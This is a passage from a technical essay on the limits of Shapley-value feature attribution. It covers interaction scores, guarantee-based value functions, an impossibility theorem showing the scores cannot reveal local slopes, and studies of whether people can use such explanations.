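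Pair scores do not help here. At order 2, k-SII gives feature 1, the irrelevant feature, a score of 0.266. This is higher than its Shapley value, and the strongest pairs score −0.25, so feature 1 still comes first. The full set of Möbius coefficients shows the cancellation. Feature 1 contributes +3/16 alone and +3/16 through its pairs, then −3/16 through its triples and −3/16 through the set of all four. Reading such a list is feasible with four features but not with twenty.

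The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its replacement value function sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, only coalitions that contain features 2, 3 and 4 are worth 1, so each of these features scores 1/3 and feature 1 scores 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also considers setting v(S) to how often the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed, but finds that the resulting scores can fail this requirement. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining database queries, suggests further Shapley-based measures as candidates.

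A drawback of the replacement is that any exception breaks a guarantee, however unlikely it is. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and x2 is 1 in only one case in a million. For the input (1, 0), guaranteeing the output requires both features, so each scores 1/2. Under marginal removal, x2 scores almost nothing. The guarantee-based score suits a safety case, where rare exceptions matter, but I think the average is still better for describing how a model usually behaves.

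### What a score can't reveal about a small change

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether raising their credit score would help. They can't learn this from the sign of that feature's Shapley value, which depends on the background data as well as the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs x1 − x2², for a person with x2 = 4. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, the average of x2² is 13 and the Shapley value of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both cases, raising x2 slightly lowers the output at a rate of about 8 per unit.

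*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every method that treats each feature of an additive model separately and whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. Two examples are marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from a baseline to the input.

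An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. The feature is always 0 or 10 in the background data. Two models both output 3 at those values, and both output 5 when the feature is 5. As the feature increases from 4 to 6, the first model's output rises from 4 to 6, while the second's falls from 6 to 4. At 5, the feature's score is 5 − 3 = 2 in both models, so no rule based only on the score can tell them apart. By changing the outputs at 0 and 10, we can also give the feature any score in either model without altering the model's behaviour near 5.

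The theorem extends this to any feature of a model class rich enough to contain such piecewise-linear functions, which includes ordinary neural networks. The user applies some rule to the score to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about each. For every rule,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

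and a coin flip already achieves 1. The only requirement on the data is that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

A worst case over all possible models may be a poor guide to trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 inputs per network. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores had predicted the direction in which the output changed, or which features it was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, as expected, because the tests involved small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

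It is fair to reply that Shapley values were never meant to measure slopes. They are based on a comparison of the input with the whole background, and the first section showed that they don't even determine the effect of removing one feature. But people commonly use them to judge whether a feature has an effect. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study which concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival.

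The theorem still applies when interactions are reported. The two models above have only one feature, so all their interactions are zero and including them adds no information. Interaction scores help to predict the output when features are missing, but even knowing those outputs exactly doesn't determine the slope.

The remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether a higher credit score would help, we can raise the credit score in the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such checks need. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ that n random trials will detect a real effect, so five trials detect it 92% of the time. If ten features change together, the number of trials needed rises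 to about 20,000.

### Whether people can use the scores

A faithful explanation is useful only if people can draw the right conclusions from it. Krishna and colleagues cite Kaur and others, who found that data scientists didn't understand interpretability tools well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Neither result comes from comparing Shapley values with interaction scores.

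Preference ratings, such as the students' rankings of image explanations described earlier, can't settle that comparison either. A better test is to show one group the Shapley values, another the interaction scores and a third no explanation, then ask everyone to predict the output after a specified change. In the running example, a reader who sees only 6, 4 and 1 would expect removing feature 2 to lower the output from 11 to 7. With the order-2 k-SII scores, the prediction is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, much closer to the true value of 2. But the reader has to pick the right three scores out of six and add them. With 20 features, removing one means leaving out 20 of the 210 scores, so people could easily make worse predictions from the explanation with the higher R².
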